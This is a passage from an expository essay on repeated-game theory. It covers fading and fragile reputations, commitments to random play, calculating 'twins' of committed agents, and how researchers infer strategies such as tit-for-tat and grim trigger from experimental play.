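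A reputation that fades can still be valuable. With the probabilities above, a kitchen that everyone knows to be strategic can earn at most about 1.67 a round in equilibrium. If customers think it might be the commitment type, and it is patient enough, it earns close to 2 on average over the whole game. Cripps and colleagues explain that the payoff result holds the initial probability fixed as players become more patient, while their result that reputations fade holds patience fixed as the number of rounds grows.

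They also suggest that lasting reputations need a source of new uncertainty, such as a type that can change. If a restaurant hired a new chef, for example, its old reviews would be weaker evidence of its present type, so customers would learn more from a short recent record than from a long one that ended years ago.

### Commitments to random play

The firm would ideally commit to exerting high effort with a probability of just over one half in each round. Customers would still buy the high-priced product, and the firm's average payoff would be almost 2.5. But customers can't observe this probability, so they have to estimate it from the firm's past actions.

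Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study this problem. In their model, the follower (here the customer) already believes that the leader (the firm) plays some fixed mixture, and responds to the frequencies it has seen. Ties go in the leader's favour. Under these assumptions, the firm's average payoffs are as follows:

| Chance of high effort in each round | Customers have seen 10 actions | Customers have seen 100 actions | Customers know the chance exactly |
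|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.75 | 1.58 | 2.50 |
| 60% | 2.07 | 2.37 | 2.40 |
| 70% | 2.21 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A firm that commits to high effort 50% of the time does badly because many samples of its actions contain less than half high effort. With 100 actions, this happens 46% of the time, and the customer then buys the low-priced product. A larger sample doesn't help, because high effort is still as likely to make up less than half of it as more than half, and the ties that favour the firm become rarer.

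Muthukumar and Sahai prove that in most games where the players' interests are not directly opposed, the best random commitment fails in this way even if the follower is only slightly uncertain. They fix this by moving the commitment a little further into the range where the follower gives the desired reply. The leader's payoff then approaches the ideal as the number of observations grows. In the table, the firm does better with 70% than with 60% if customers have seen ten actions, but worse if they have seen 100.

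*When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a leader loses because the follower must infer its strategy. For several kinds of game, the paper shows that the loss after k interactions is at most proportional to 1/√k, so halving this limit takes four times as many interactions. The limit also falls as the strategy becomes less random. When people interacted with an autonomous car in a driving simulator, the car did better with less random strategies, although more random ones would have been better if people had known the car's strategy exactly.

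In Karabag and colleagues' model, a leader that never randomises loses nothing after the first interaction. In the earlier example of the reputation model, up to six customers may doubt the firm, even though the commitment type never randomises there either. The results differ because Karabag and colleagues' follower assumes the leader will keep using the same strategy, while the firm's customers doubt that it will.

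An agent may also prefer its partner to misjudge its commitment. In a zero-sum game that Muthukumar and Sahai study, the leader's best commitment earns 1/2 if the follower knows it exactly. If the follower has seen only one action, the same commitment earns 3/4 on average, because the follower often chooses the wrong reply. Muthukumar and Sahai show that leaders can gain only a limited amount from such mistakes, and that the gain shrinks as the follower sees more actions.

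### Seeing actions but not what prompted them

Even a complete list of actions can leave out what the agent knew when it acted. Fudenberg and Levine noted that their result needs modification when players don't move simultaneously, because different strategies of the patient player can then be observationally equivalent. Luo and Wolitzky (2024), in *Marginal Reputation*, show how the agent's payoffs can help partners infer which strategy it is playing when several would leave the same record.

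In their main example, a defender faces a series of potential attackers. Each decides whether to attack, and the defender receives a private signal about this that is correct with probability p. The defender then fights or holds back. Later attackers see whether it fought, but not what signal it had received. Its payoffs are:

| | No attack detected | Attack detected |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender holds back** | 1 | y |
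| **Defender fights** | x | 0 |

Both x and y lie between 0 and 1, so holding back always gives the defender a higher payoff in the current round. The defender would most like to commit to fighting only when its signal indicates an attack. If nobody attacks and the signal is right 90% of the time, it will fight in one round out of ten. A defender that fought at random in one round out of ten would produce the same record but would deter nobody.

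Luo and Wolitzky call a strategy confound-defeating if it earns the agent strictly more than any other strategy that produces the same frequencies of observed actions. This must hold for every way the partners might reasonably play if they knew only those frequencies. To check the condition here, we can compare two equally likely signals and let the defender fight after only one of them. Its two payoffs add up to 0 + 1 = 1 if it fights after detecting an attack and holds back otherwise, and to x + y if it does the opposite.

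If x + y is less than 1, a strategic defender that is going to fight a given number of times prefers to fight when it has detected an attack. Attackers who see it fight at the expected rate can therefore infer when it fights. With p = 0.9, x = 0.3 and y = 0.4, a very patient defender earns at least about 0.9 in every equilibrium, even if the commitment type is unlikely.

If x + y is greater than 1, a strategic defender would rather fight when it has not detected an attack, so attackers who think it is probably strategic have no reason to be deterred by its past fights. With x = 0.7, y = 0.6 and a very unlikely commitment type, the defender's payoff falls to about 0.64, the most it could secure against a hostile opponent.

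Another of Luo and Wolitzky's examples concerns a chef who knows whether the day's fish is good. Customers can learn how carefully the chef has cooked in the past, but not how good the fish was. If careful cooking is harder when the fish is bad, customers can infer that a chef who was careful half the time was careful when the fish was good. They can't infer this if careful cooking is harder when the fish is good.

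The condition helps partners work out the agent's strategy, but not its type. In the favourable case, the attackers end up believing that the defender is either the commitment type or a strategic player that behaves almost identically. A different commitment type could fight at random at the same rate, because it ignores payoffs. Luo and Wolitzky's result holds only if the attackers initially think this type is much less likely than the one that fights when it detects an attack.

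### Expecting the wrong evidence

Customers may also be wrong about what record to expect from a committed restaurant. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, considers customers who expect slightly too much of a committed restaurant, perhaps because they associate commitment with exceptional quality control. In the earlier restaurant example, high effort produces a good meal 90% of the time. Suppose customers believe that a committed kitchen would produce one 91% of the time, but correctly understand how a strategic kitchen's effort affects its meals.

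Vong proves that a very patient strategic kitchen then earns no more than it would if everyone knew its type. Its payoff limit is about 1.67 instead of almost 2, and would be the same if customers were wrong by a tenth of a percentage point. The kitchen can produce good meals at most 90% of the time, so it can't match the record customers expect from the commitment type. In equilibrium, customers also predict a strategic kitchen's behaviour correctly, so in the long run its record fits the strategic type better.

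A committed kitchen could suffer from the same mistake. If customers expected a strategic kitchen to exert high effort every night, they would slowly conclude that the committed one was strategic too, because its 90% success rate matches that expectation exactly. The odds they gave the commitment type would typically take about 7,800 meals to fall a hundredfold. Vong's result concerns players whose patience approaches the maximum, for whom that delay is negligible. A kitchen that cared mostly about its first few years might lose very little.

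An error in the other direction would not do this damage. If customers expected only 89% good meals from a committed kitchen, a strategic one could match that rate by exerting high effort about 97% of the time. Vong shows that reputation effects survive whenever some mixture of the player's actions would produce the signals that partners expect from the commitment type. The player then builds a reputation for that mixture, whether or not the commitment type uses it.

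Sometimes the player can't match even a slightly lower standard. Suppose some reviews are inconclusive, and effort doesn't change how many. If customers expect a committed restaurant to receive slightly fewer inconclusive reviews than it really would, the restaurant can't meet that expectation, and it again loses the benefit of possibly being committed. The benefit may return if customers are also badly wrong about the strategic type, because the commitment type could then be the better of two poor explanations for the reviews.

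## Can a committed agent be told from one that calculates?

An observer who knew an agent's whole strategy, including what it would do against partners it has never met, could predict every move but might still not know the reason for it. For example, an agent that has bound itself to tit-for-tat has the same strategy as one that plays tit-for-tat because it expects to profit.

Game theorists ran into this problem while explaining why people cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas of known length. Two players who care only about their own points, and who both know this, should defect throughout. Both will defect in the last round whatever has happened before, so cooperating in the round before it can't earn them anything later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In experiments, though, players often cooperate for some time. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners'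 Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt about whether the other player is strategic could explain this. In the paper's model, the partner thinks there is a probability q that the agent can play only tit-for-tat, and that otherwise it is strategic.

### Imitating tit-for-tat

Relative to mutual defection, mutual cooperation is worth 4 points a round, a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Suppose n rounds remain, including the current one, and the partner has just cooperated. If the strategic agent defects now, it reveals that it isn't playing tit-for-tat, which would have cooperated. Both players then defect to the end, so the agent gets at most 5 points over the n rounds.

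If the agent cooperates instead, it loses at most 1 point now and leaves the partner unsure whether it is strategic or plays tit-for-tat. The partner can always cooperate until the agent defects and then defect for good. With this strategy, the partner would gain 4 points a round against tit-for-tat and lose at most 1 point in total against a strategic agent, so it can expect roughly 4q for each remaining round. An agent that plays tit-for-tat always finishes within 6 points of its partner, because it exploits the partner in return before it can be exploited again. Allowing for a round in which the partner may have to make up for an earlier defection, the agent can expect at least 4q(n − 2) − 8 from the later rounds. Cooperating is therefore better if 4q(n − 2) − 9 is more than 5, that is, if n exceeds 3.5/q + 2.

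If q is 10%, this limit is 37 rounds. In a game of 200 rounds, the strategic agent plays exactly like tit-for-tat for at least the first 163, and the probability its partner assigns to its being committed stays at 10% throughout those rounds. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose, so the imitation could last longer. They also show that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper bound that depends on q but not on the length of the game.

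Cooperation can survive even if the partner knows that the agent is strategic. As long as the agent isn't sure that the partner knows, it will keep imitating a committed agent, and the partner will pretend to be fooled because cooperation benefits the partner too.

An observer who knew the whole strategy could still tell these two agents apart. If the partner cooperates to the end, tit-for-tat cooperates in the last round and the strategic agent defects. But another calculating agent might cooperate in the last round too.

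### A calculating twin for every plan

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that every commitment type in a game of fixed, finite length has a "twin". The twin is free to play anything and maximises its expected payoff, but its only rationalizable plan is the commitment type's plan. A plan is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the other player, whose plan must in turn be a best reply to some belief, and so on.

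We could easily build such an agent by giving it 1 point for following tit-for-tat to the end and 0 for anything else, but that payoff isn't a sum of payoffs from separate rounds, as payoffs in a repeated game are supposed to be. If the agent knows its payoffs in each round and we may change only those, we can commit it only to always cooperating or always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The twin's payoffs do add up round by round, and it plays tit-for-tat because it doesn't know what they are.

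A made-up game of three rounds shows the idea. In each round the twin gets 1 point for taking the right action and 0 for the wrong one, whatever its partner does. The right action is the same every time, but the twin doesn't know which it is and sees no payoffs until the game is over. It starts out 60% sure that cooperating is right. It also treats the partner's moves as clues, and believes that the first move matches the right action with probability 70% and the second with probability 90%. Bayes' rule then gives:

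| Partner's actions so far | Twin's probability that cooperating is right | Twin's action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | C |
| C | 78% | C |
| D | 39% | D |
| C, C | 97% | C |
| C, D | 28% | D |
| D, C | 85% | C |
| D, D | 7% | D |

These seven answers make up tit-for-tat. In the full proof, Weinstein and Yildiz must also explain why a partner would move as the twin expects, so they add new kinds of partner with their own beliefs.

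Clues alone can't produce every plan. One example is the plan to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, whatever the partner does. If the twin would think it right to defect whatever clue it received, it should already think so in the first round. For such plans, Weinstein and Yildiz add a reward. The twin likes one of the partner's actions and believes that the partner is certain to take it in the last round if the twin has followed the plan until then. Departing from the plan lowers that chance to one half or less.

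The reward has to outweigh whatever the twin could gain by departing from the plan earlier. In a ten-round game, the proof gives the twin's own action less than 1/19 of the weight in its payoff, and the partner's action the rest. The twin then loses more than 9/19 if it departs from the plan, and would gain less than 9/19 from nine rounds of better actions. No reward follows the last round, but by then the twin has learned from the partner's moves which action is right.

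The last step is to put the twin into the original game without disturbing the other players. Suppose an ordinary partner, who has the usual payoffs and knows them, gives the commitment type a probability of 1%. Weinstein and Yildiz replace that type with its twin, at the same 1%, and add the unusual partners that the twin's beliefs require. These partners can be very unlikely. If their total probability is 0.1%, the twin is at least 90% sure that it faces an ordinary partner. It still follows the plan because it expects to earn 0 against an ordinary partner whatever it does, so its choice depends only on what it expects to earn against the unusual ones.

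The ordinary players now face the same strategic problem as before, with the same solutions under a wide range of solution concepts. A researcher with records of many games might be unable to reject one model without rejecting the other, because the difference between their predicted frequencies can be smaller than the sampling noise. Knowing the agent's plan for every partner therefore doesn't show that the agent is bound to it. An accidental defection might still help distinguish the twin from the commitment type, because the theorem covers the twin's behaviour only while it follows the plan. After the defection, the two may act differently.

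### Where the theorem stops

The twin is odd because it doesn't know its own payoffs. If the twin in the example saw its points after each round, it would know the right action after one move and stop copying. Weinstein and Yildiz say that some interesting plans still have twins when every player knows its own payoffs, but they don't know whether all plans do.

Kreps and colleagues had already tried a model of this kind, in which each player suspects that the other may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Both must have this suspicion for them to cooperate until the last few rounds, and even then they may not cooperate at all. A small chance that a player uses tit-for-tat has a stronger effect because it guarantees cooperation in a long enough game.

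The theorem also requires that the payoffs could differ a lot from those in the table. Weinstein and Yildiz prove an opposing result for dominance-solvable games, in which the players can discard bad actions one after another until each has only one left. Suppose it is common knowledge that every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is within less than half a point of its value in the table, meaning that both players know this, both know that both know it, and so on. Defecting in a single round then still beats cooperating, since a payoff of 6 stays above 5.5 and a payoff of 5 stays below it. Both players therefore defect in the last round, and so in every earlier one, however long the game is.

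An agent may cooperate under these conditions because the players are unsure of something other than payoffs, so its cooperation does not show that anyone is committed, or even that anyone suspects commitment. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

Finally, the proof covers only games that end. Weinstein and Yildiz think a similar result is feasible for endless games if the commitments last for a finite time, but they do not pursue it.

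### Changing the payoffs or the information

The twin and the committed agent behave alike in the original game, but they have different reasons, and an observer may be able to remove one agent's reasons without touching the other's. In the three-round example, the observer could try the following before play begins:

| What the observer does | Agent bound to tit-for-tat | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every payoff | Copies the partner | Copies the partner |
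| Proves that cooperating is right | Copies the partner | Always cooperates |
| Proves that defecting is right | Copies the partner | Always defects |
| Proves that the partner's moves are random | Copies the partner | Always cooperates |

The change has to be large enough to alter the twin's choice. A hint in favour of cooperating that the twin considers 60% reliable would leave all seven of its answers unchanged, so an observer who saw no reaction would learn nothing about which agent it was. A reaction isn't conclusive either, since an agent may have committed to tit-for-tat only while the payoffs stay the same.

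In the experiments in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller varied whether people could build a reputation and manipulated their beliefs that the opponent was irrational or altruistic. The subjects' responses strongly supported the model by Kreps and colleagues. This suggests that much of their cooperation was calculated.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how far an observer can predict the effect of a change without making it, when the agent maximises its expected payoff and correctly predicts what its actions do in familiar conditions. In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure varies. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 40%, so the system prefers A. Then every patient takes a second drug that fixes blood pressure at one level.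 The system may believe that A will now succeed 80% of the time and B 20%, or that A will succeed 40% of the time and B 80%. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, but the first leads the system to choose A and the second leads it to choose B.

The observer can sometimes do better. In this example, it could rule out B if two shares added up to more than 100%: the share of all A patients who had the fixed blood pressure and recovered, and the share of all B patients who had it and did not recover. Here the shares are 40% and 20%, and the fixed blood pressure occurs in 40% of patients. If it occurred in 80% and the treatments worked equally well at that level, the shares would be 80% and 40%, and the observer would know that the system would still choose A. Similarly, a record of play better predicts how the agent will respond to new payoffs if the agent has often faced similar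 ones.

### Preferences and planning

Even a complete record of the agent's responses to such changes would not show what it wants, according to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function, which gives the value it places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns that reward function into conduct. They assume that the observer already knows exactly what the agent does in every situation. Many pairs still fit. For an agent that plays tit-for-tat, they include these:

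| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plays tit-for-tat whatever it wants |
| To do what tit-for-tat prescribes | Takes the action it wants most at the moment |
| To avoid what tit-for-tat prescribes | Takes the action it wants least at the moment |
| As many points as possible | Looks ahead and picks the plan it expects to be best |
| As few points as possible | Looks ahead and picks the plan it expects to be worst |

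An agent that wants nothing is essentially a commitment type. Any reward function is consistent with any behavior, because some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. For example, an agent that starts to defect when defecting becomes more profitable may want points and plan well, or it may want to lose points and plan badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not count against the stranger pairs, which we would normally dismiss as contrived, if we measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The pairs in the top three rows need little more than a description of the conduct itself, so hardly anything could be shorter. The programs for the bottom two rows are about equally long, since a program that searches for the worst plan is about as short as one that searches for the best.

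They also argue that the pair a sensible person would choose is more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to describe the agent's biases in detail. This part of the argument is less secure. A critic has objected that human conduct is so complex that the sensible pair may be the shortest way to produce it, and that the same argument would prevent physicists from using simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions. Even if the objection succeeds, simplicity doesn't clearly favour an agent that wants points over one that wants to lose them.

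Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what agents want or how they reason, and can't get these from observation alone. People often agree about what someone wants, so they presumably share such assumptions. Rough assumptions may be enough. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) presents a method that assumes an agent plans with limited foresight and picks its goal from a finite list. The method still worked fairly well when the agent planned differently, and it also worked on data from people.

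Beliefs may be harder to infer than goals. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tested whether both could be inferred from agents' behaviour in a navigation task, and identified motivations almost perfectly but belief systems less than half the time. Those belief systems were general outlooks, such as neutrality, so they are only loosely comparable to the twin's beliefs about payoffs. The paper suggests asking agents to explain their decisions or respond to hypothetical cases, which could expose a twin that answered honestly.

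The working definition of a committing agent avoids part of this problem, because it concerns what the agent would do and not what it feels. But it also requires the agent to keep its commitment when it would gain by breaking it, and whether it would gain depends on what it values. An experimenter can set the points in the last round but not how much a subject cares about them, so an agent that cooperates in that round may have resisted a temptation or may not have faced one.

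### When a prediction is enough

A partner that only wants to predict the agent's next move can mostly ignore whether the agent is committed or calculating. The partner's best reply to tit-for-tat is the same whether the agent is committed, calculating or trying to lose. As the firm's customers showed, a partner can learn to predict an agent perfectly without learning its type. Weinstein and Yildiz's result supports this more strongly, since an ordinary partner has no reason to treat the twin differently from the commitment type.

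This defence works only while the game stays the same. Suppose the partner gets 5 from trusting an agent that cooperates, 0 from trusting one that defects, and 4 from a safe alternative. Before the agent acts, circumstances may change in a way that would make a calculating agent defect. If the agent is calculating, trusting it is worthwhile only when the chance of such a change is below 20%. If it is committed, the partner should trust it whatever the chance.

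The difference also matters to a partner that wants to change the agent's behavior. A calculating agent may respond to better information or a different payoff, while a committed agent may first have to be released from its commitment.

In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) found in online experiments that helping without first checking the personal cost was a sign of trustworthiness, although the evidence that observers trusted such helpers more was mixed. Punishing without checking the cost was not a sign of trustworthiness. A partner might therefore learn more from an agent that keeps a promise to help without checking the cost than from one that carries out a threat without checking it.

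## How well do statistical methods recover strategies from recorded play?

Researchers who study how people play repeated games usually have only a record of what their subjects did. Most try to identify which strategy a subject followed, without explaining why. Even this requires assumptions, because many strategies fit any one record, so researchers usually consider a limited set of strategies and pool the records of many games.

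### Machines that reproduce a record exactly

Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006), in *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*, had pairs of people play a trust game. Each player starts a round with 40 cents. The sender can end the round by keeping her money, or she can send it to the receiver, in which case it doubles. The receiver then has $1.20 and either keeps it all or gives the sender half. Subjects first played 20 games that had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, and then 20 games of five rounds each.

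The candidate strategies were finite automata. They included every machine with one or two states, along with some that stop cooperating after a certain round or punish for a fixed number of rounds, which made 18 for senders and 32 for receivers. A machine fits a game if it would have answered the partner's moves with exactly the subject's actions. Engle-Warnick and Slonim looked for the set of machines that together fit the most games. Because an extra machine can never make the fit worse, they added one only if it accounted for at least another 5% of the games, or 14 games out of 280. These are the results for the games of uncertain length:

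| Machines in the set | Sender games fitted | Gain | Receiver games fitted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | | 161 | |
| 2 | 211 | 9 | 192 | 31 |
| 3 | 218 | 7 | 212 | 20 |
| 4 | 222 | 4 | 224 | 12 |

By this rule, one machine describes the senders and three describe the receivers. The sender machine is grim trigger, which sends until the receiver keeps the money once and then never sends again. The most common receiver machine returns the money but responds to a refusal to send with one round of punishment.

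Engle-Warnick and Slonim then checked the machines against a second sample of games, played by different people. Grim trigger fitted 72% of the sender games in the first sample and 67% in the second. The results changed more for receivers in the five-round games, where six machines met the 5% rule in the first sample but the second supported a set of only three.

The 72% figure (202 of 280 games) overstates the evidence for grim trigger. A sender who always sends would fit 170 of the games. No two machines with at most two states each fit more than 211 games between them, so at least 170 + 202 − 211 = 161 games fit both grim trigger and unconditional sending and can't be used to tell them apart. Between 32 and 41 games fit only grim trigger, and at most nine fit only unconditional sending. This is still good evidence that senders who lost their money were more likely to stop for good than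 to keep sending, but it comes from a small part of the data.

A player's defection can also hide the rest of its strategy. Receivers kept the money in the first round of 11% of the games. Most senders then stopped sending, so Engle-Warnick and Slonim saw what these receivers did next in only 3% of the games. They inferred a different machine for these receivers from each of three samples: the first ten games, the last ten, and all twenty.

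Exact matching suits short games, in which people have little time to make mistakes or change their minds. Engle-Warnick and Slonim also tried a model that allowed for mistakes, but it could not recover the strategies used in simulated games of about five rounds.

### Machines that make mistakes

A model that allows for mistakes can recover strategies if it combines all the games that each subject played. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller (2004) represent each strategy as a machine whose states each have a probability of cooperating, so a single mistake no longer rules out a strategy. They set prior probabilities for the number of strategies in the population, the number of states in each machine and the rules for moving between states. They then use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities from the recorded play and to calculate how likely each subject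 is to be using each machine.

A test of the method used eight artificial players, four playing grim trigger and four playing tit-for-tat. Each player took the action its strategy called for 85% of the time. With the number of strategies fixed at two, the method sorted all eight players correctly. For each strategy, it gave the true rules for moving between states a probability of 89%, up from about 0.14% before any data were included. It was worse at counting strategies, giving a 77% probability that there were three rather than two.

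This test was favourable because the artificial players' partners chose at random. Half the partners cooperated 60% of the time and the other half 40%, so they kept creating situations in which grim trigger and tit-for-tat differ. Partners who wanted to cooperate would have created far fewer of these situations.

Engle-Warnick and colleagues also applied the method to eight students in Montreal who played 20 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The students almost certainly did not all use the same strategy. Assuming there were two strategies, five students probably used a three-state machine that cooperates 42% of the time in its starting state. Depending on what the partner does, it then moves to a state where it nearly always cooperates or one where it nearly always defects.

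The other three usually defected first and then tended to copy their partner's last action. For this machine, 16 sets of rules each had a probability between 3.0% and 3.3%. They agreed on four of the machine's eight transitions between states. The 16 included tit-for-tat but not grim trigger, so even this small experiment gave some evidence about how these students punished.

### Estimating the mix of strategies in a population

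Most recent work on the prisoner's dilemma uses the strategy frequency estimation method, which goes back to a 2011 study by Dal Bó and Fréchette. The analyst lists some strategies and assumes that each subject uses one of them throughout, but takes the action it prescribes only with probability β. Suppose a subject made n choices, of which m match what strategy k prescribes given the history so far. If she uses strategy k, the probability of her choices is

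P(i, k) = β^m × (1 − β)^(n − m),

where i stands for the subject. The analyst doesn't know which strategy she uses, so this probability has to be averaged over the list, with each strategy weighted by its share φ of the population. The method chooses the shares and β to maximise the log-likelihood of everyone's choices:

ln L = Σᵢ ln[φ₁P(i, 1) + φ₂P(i, 2) + … + φ_K P(i, K)].

For example, suppose that the partner plays C, C, D, C, C, C and the subject plays C, C, C, D, C, C. With β = 0.9, each additional match makes a strategy nine times as likely:

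| Strategy | Prescribed actions | Matches | Probability of the subject's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C, C, C, D, C, C | 6 | 0.53 |
| Unconditional cooperation | C, C, C, C, C, C | 5 | 0.059 |
| Grim trigger | C, C, C, D, D, D | 4 | 0.0066 |
| Always defect | D, D, D, D, D, D | 1 | 0.000009 |

Suppose 100 subjects meet this partner. Sixty play like this subject, and the other forty play C, C, C, D, D, D. The method correctly estimates that 60% use tit-for-tat, 40% use grim trigger, and none make mistakes (β = 1).

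The method can also work well when subjects make mistakes. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) tests it on 32 simulated subjects of four types who follow their strategies 90% of the time. In two versions of the game, the average estimate of each type's share is within one percentage point of the true share. With more noise, the method has trouble recovering the shares in one version. But all of the simulated subjects use strategies on the list, and an analyst of real play can't assume that real subjects do.

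### A missing strategy

If we take tit-for-tat off the list in the example, the method estimates that 54% of the subjects cooperate unconditionally and 46% use grim trigger, with β = 0.89. Nobody in the population cooperates unconditionally, but the method assigns that strategy to most of the subjects who punished a defection and treats their punishment as a mistake.

The analyst would not suspect a problem from the estimated error rate of 11%, because real subjects often seem to make at least as many mistakes. In the human data in *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, β ranges from 0.82 to 0.89. The reanalysis by Bigoni and colleagues, in which Payback took most of the support from tit-for-tat, suggests that an incomplete list of strategies can mislead researchers in practice too.

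A longer list makes such omissions less likely but requires more data. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) compares how people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with AI partners and with each other. It includes only the most common strategies, on the grounds that with fairly short histories, a long list risks overfitting and may leave each strategy's share undetermined.

*Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (2016) searches all strategies with up to a given number of states rather than a list of named ones, which lowers the risk of leaving out a simple strategy. It uses 135,388 decisions from prisoner's dilemma experiments and sets aside 20% of them to test its predictions.

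### Strategies that never diverge

Suppose tit-for-tat and grim trigger are both among the candidate strategies, but no partner ever defects. Each subject's choices are then equally likely under either strategy. The log-likelihood depends only on the two strategies' combined share, so shares of 60% and 40% fit exactly as well as 10% and 90%. Adding subjects whose partners never defect doesn't help estimate the split.

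Usually a few partners defect, and the estimate then depends on the subjects who met them. Suppose that 80 of 100 subjects see only cooperation and the other 20 see an early defection. Of those 20, 12 respond with tit-for-tat and 8 with grim trigger. The estimate for the whole population is then 60% tit-for-tat, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, as in a study of 20 people, instead of the 5 or so expected with 100. Applying the estimate to everyone also requires assuming that subjects whose partners defected are like those whose partners didn't.

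Grim trigger and unconditional cooperation look the same when no one defects, which can make it hard to compare treatments. Among people playing with an AI partner in *Playing Against the Machine*, the estimated share of grim trigger was 55.6% when players could communicate only before the game and 12.4% when they could communicate repeatedly. With repeated communication, the method classified 40.1% as unconditional cooperators. Repeated communication may really have made people more tolerant of defection. But if it also made defections rarer, more of the records would fit both strategies, and the estimates would be weaker evidence of that change.

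### Asking people for their strategies

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by asking subjects what they would do in situations that may never arise. Subjects have a reason to answer carefully if their stated strategies then play on their behalf for real money. Dal Bó and Fréchette elicited strategies in roughly this way and compared them with what statistical methods inferred from the same people's round-by-round choices. The methods recovered the strategies fairly well.

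This comparison is better evidence than a simulation because the strategies came from people, but it doesn't prove that people had these strategies in mind before anyone asked. Engle-Warnick and Slonim preferred to infer strategies from actions partly because eliciting them requires subjects to consider every contingency, which may change how they decide. In public goods games, where players choose how much to contribute to a shared pot, earlier work has found that people's play often agrees with their elicited plans.

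Another criticism concerns the kinds of strategies that researchers consider. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021), in *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that the evidence for always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger usually comes from analyses that consider only pure strategies, which never randomise except by mistake. They reanalysed 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments and let subjects cooperate with any probability after each outcome of the previous round. Three types emerged:

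| Type | First round | After mutual cooperation | After only one player defected | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Cautious cooperator | Sometimes cooperates | Cooperates | Randomises | Defects |
| Strong cooperator | Usually cooperates | Cooperates | Randomises | Defects |

These descriptions leave out small probabilities of acting differently. Backhaus and Breitmoser also calculated an upper bound on how well pure strategies could fit the data, even if subjects could switch strategies between games. The three types fitted significantly better than this bound.

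If they are right, some of the apparent difference between tit-for-tat and grim trigger players is due to chance. Two strong cooperators might follow the same random rule after a partner's defection, with one returning to cooperation and the other continuing to defect. A method that considers only pure strategies could label the first tit-for-tat and the second grim trigger. Asking subjects for their strategies would settle the matter only if they could say that they would randomise. Earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about whether people randomise, so Romero and Rosokha (2023) sought direct evidence.

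Backhaus and Breitmoser explain the cooperators' strategies by a dislike of unequal payoffs, a failure to look beyond the present round, and a belief that the partner is of the same type. With just four parameters, this explanation achieves 93% of the possible improvement over predicting that cooperators choose at random. If this is right, the cooperators have other reasons to cooperate and need not be committing agents. But Backhaus and Breitmoser infer those reasons from the choices they are trying to explain.

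Asking people about their beliefs provides separate evidence. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* reports an experiment in which subjects stated what they expected their partner to do in each round. Subjects who used different strategies had different beliefs, and most strategies made sense given their users' beliefs. This makes it more plausible that many subjects were calculating. A subject who kept cooperating even though she expected to lose by it would be a better candidate for a committing agent or an altruist.

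### How people read a record

People who infer strategies from records also have to choose among those that fit. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, subjects built small machines to fit histories of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They identified unconditional strategies, strategies that punish, and strategies that count rounds. When more than one strategy fit, they tended to choose one that punishes.

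Experience with people could justify expecting a player to punish defection, even if the player's partner has never defected. In the trust game, senders who lost their money stopped sending for good much more often than they kept sending. The same expectation could be wrong for an unfamiliar kind of agent.

When subjects chose a machine that did not fit the history, it tended to be more complicated than necessary and to include forgiveness and rewards for cooperation. Observers like these subjects might credit an agent with more elaborate social behaviour than the record supports.

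### Intentions inferred from contributions

Some methods try to recover what a player wants as well as what it does. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in repeated public goods games. Each participant decides how much of an endowment to put into a shared pot that pays out equally to everyone. In a group of four where each unit contributed pays 0.4 to every member, contributing one unit earns the group 1.6 but leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off.

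The researchers first group participants whose contributions rise and fall in similar ways, even if at different times. They then fit a model in which a participant has a latent (not directly observed) intention at any moment, either cooperative or defective, and may switch between the two. An intention here is a reward function that would make the participant's choices sensible while it lasts. The researchers estimate the reward functions and the pattern of switching from the choices.

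About 21.4% of the participants are "Switchers", who often reverse their intentions. Earlier studies put between 16% and 32% of behaviour in leftover categories such as "confused" or "others". Hausladen and colleagues argue that much of this behaviour has a pattern worth modelling.

To check their groups, they tried several clustering methods and repeated the analysis 100 times with random samples of 80% of the participants. These checks can show that the groups are stable, but they use the same contributions that produced the groups, so they aren't independent evidence that anyone had the inferred intentions. Asking participants during the game what they were trying to achieve would provide some independent evidence.

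A player can also reverse its actions without changing its strategy. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they then take turns defecting and look changeable, although each follows one fixed rule. Hausladen and colleagues recommend patience with Switchers because their brief defections often reverse. That advice could be sound even if the intentions attributed to Switchers are only a convenient description of their play, because it depends on what the players do next.

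### Testing whether any candidate fits

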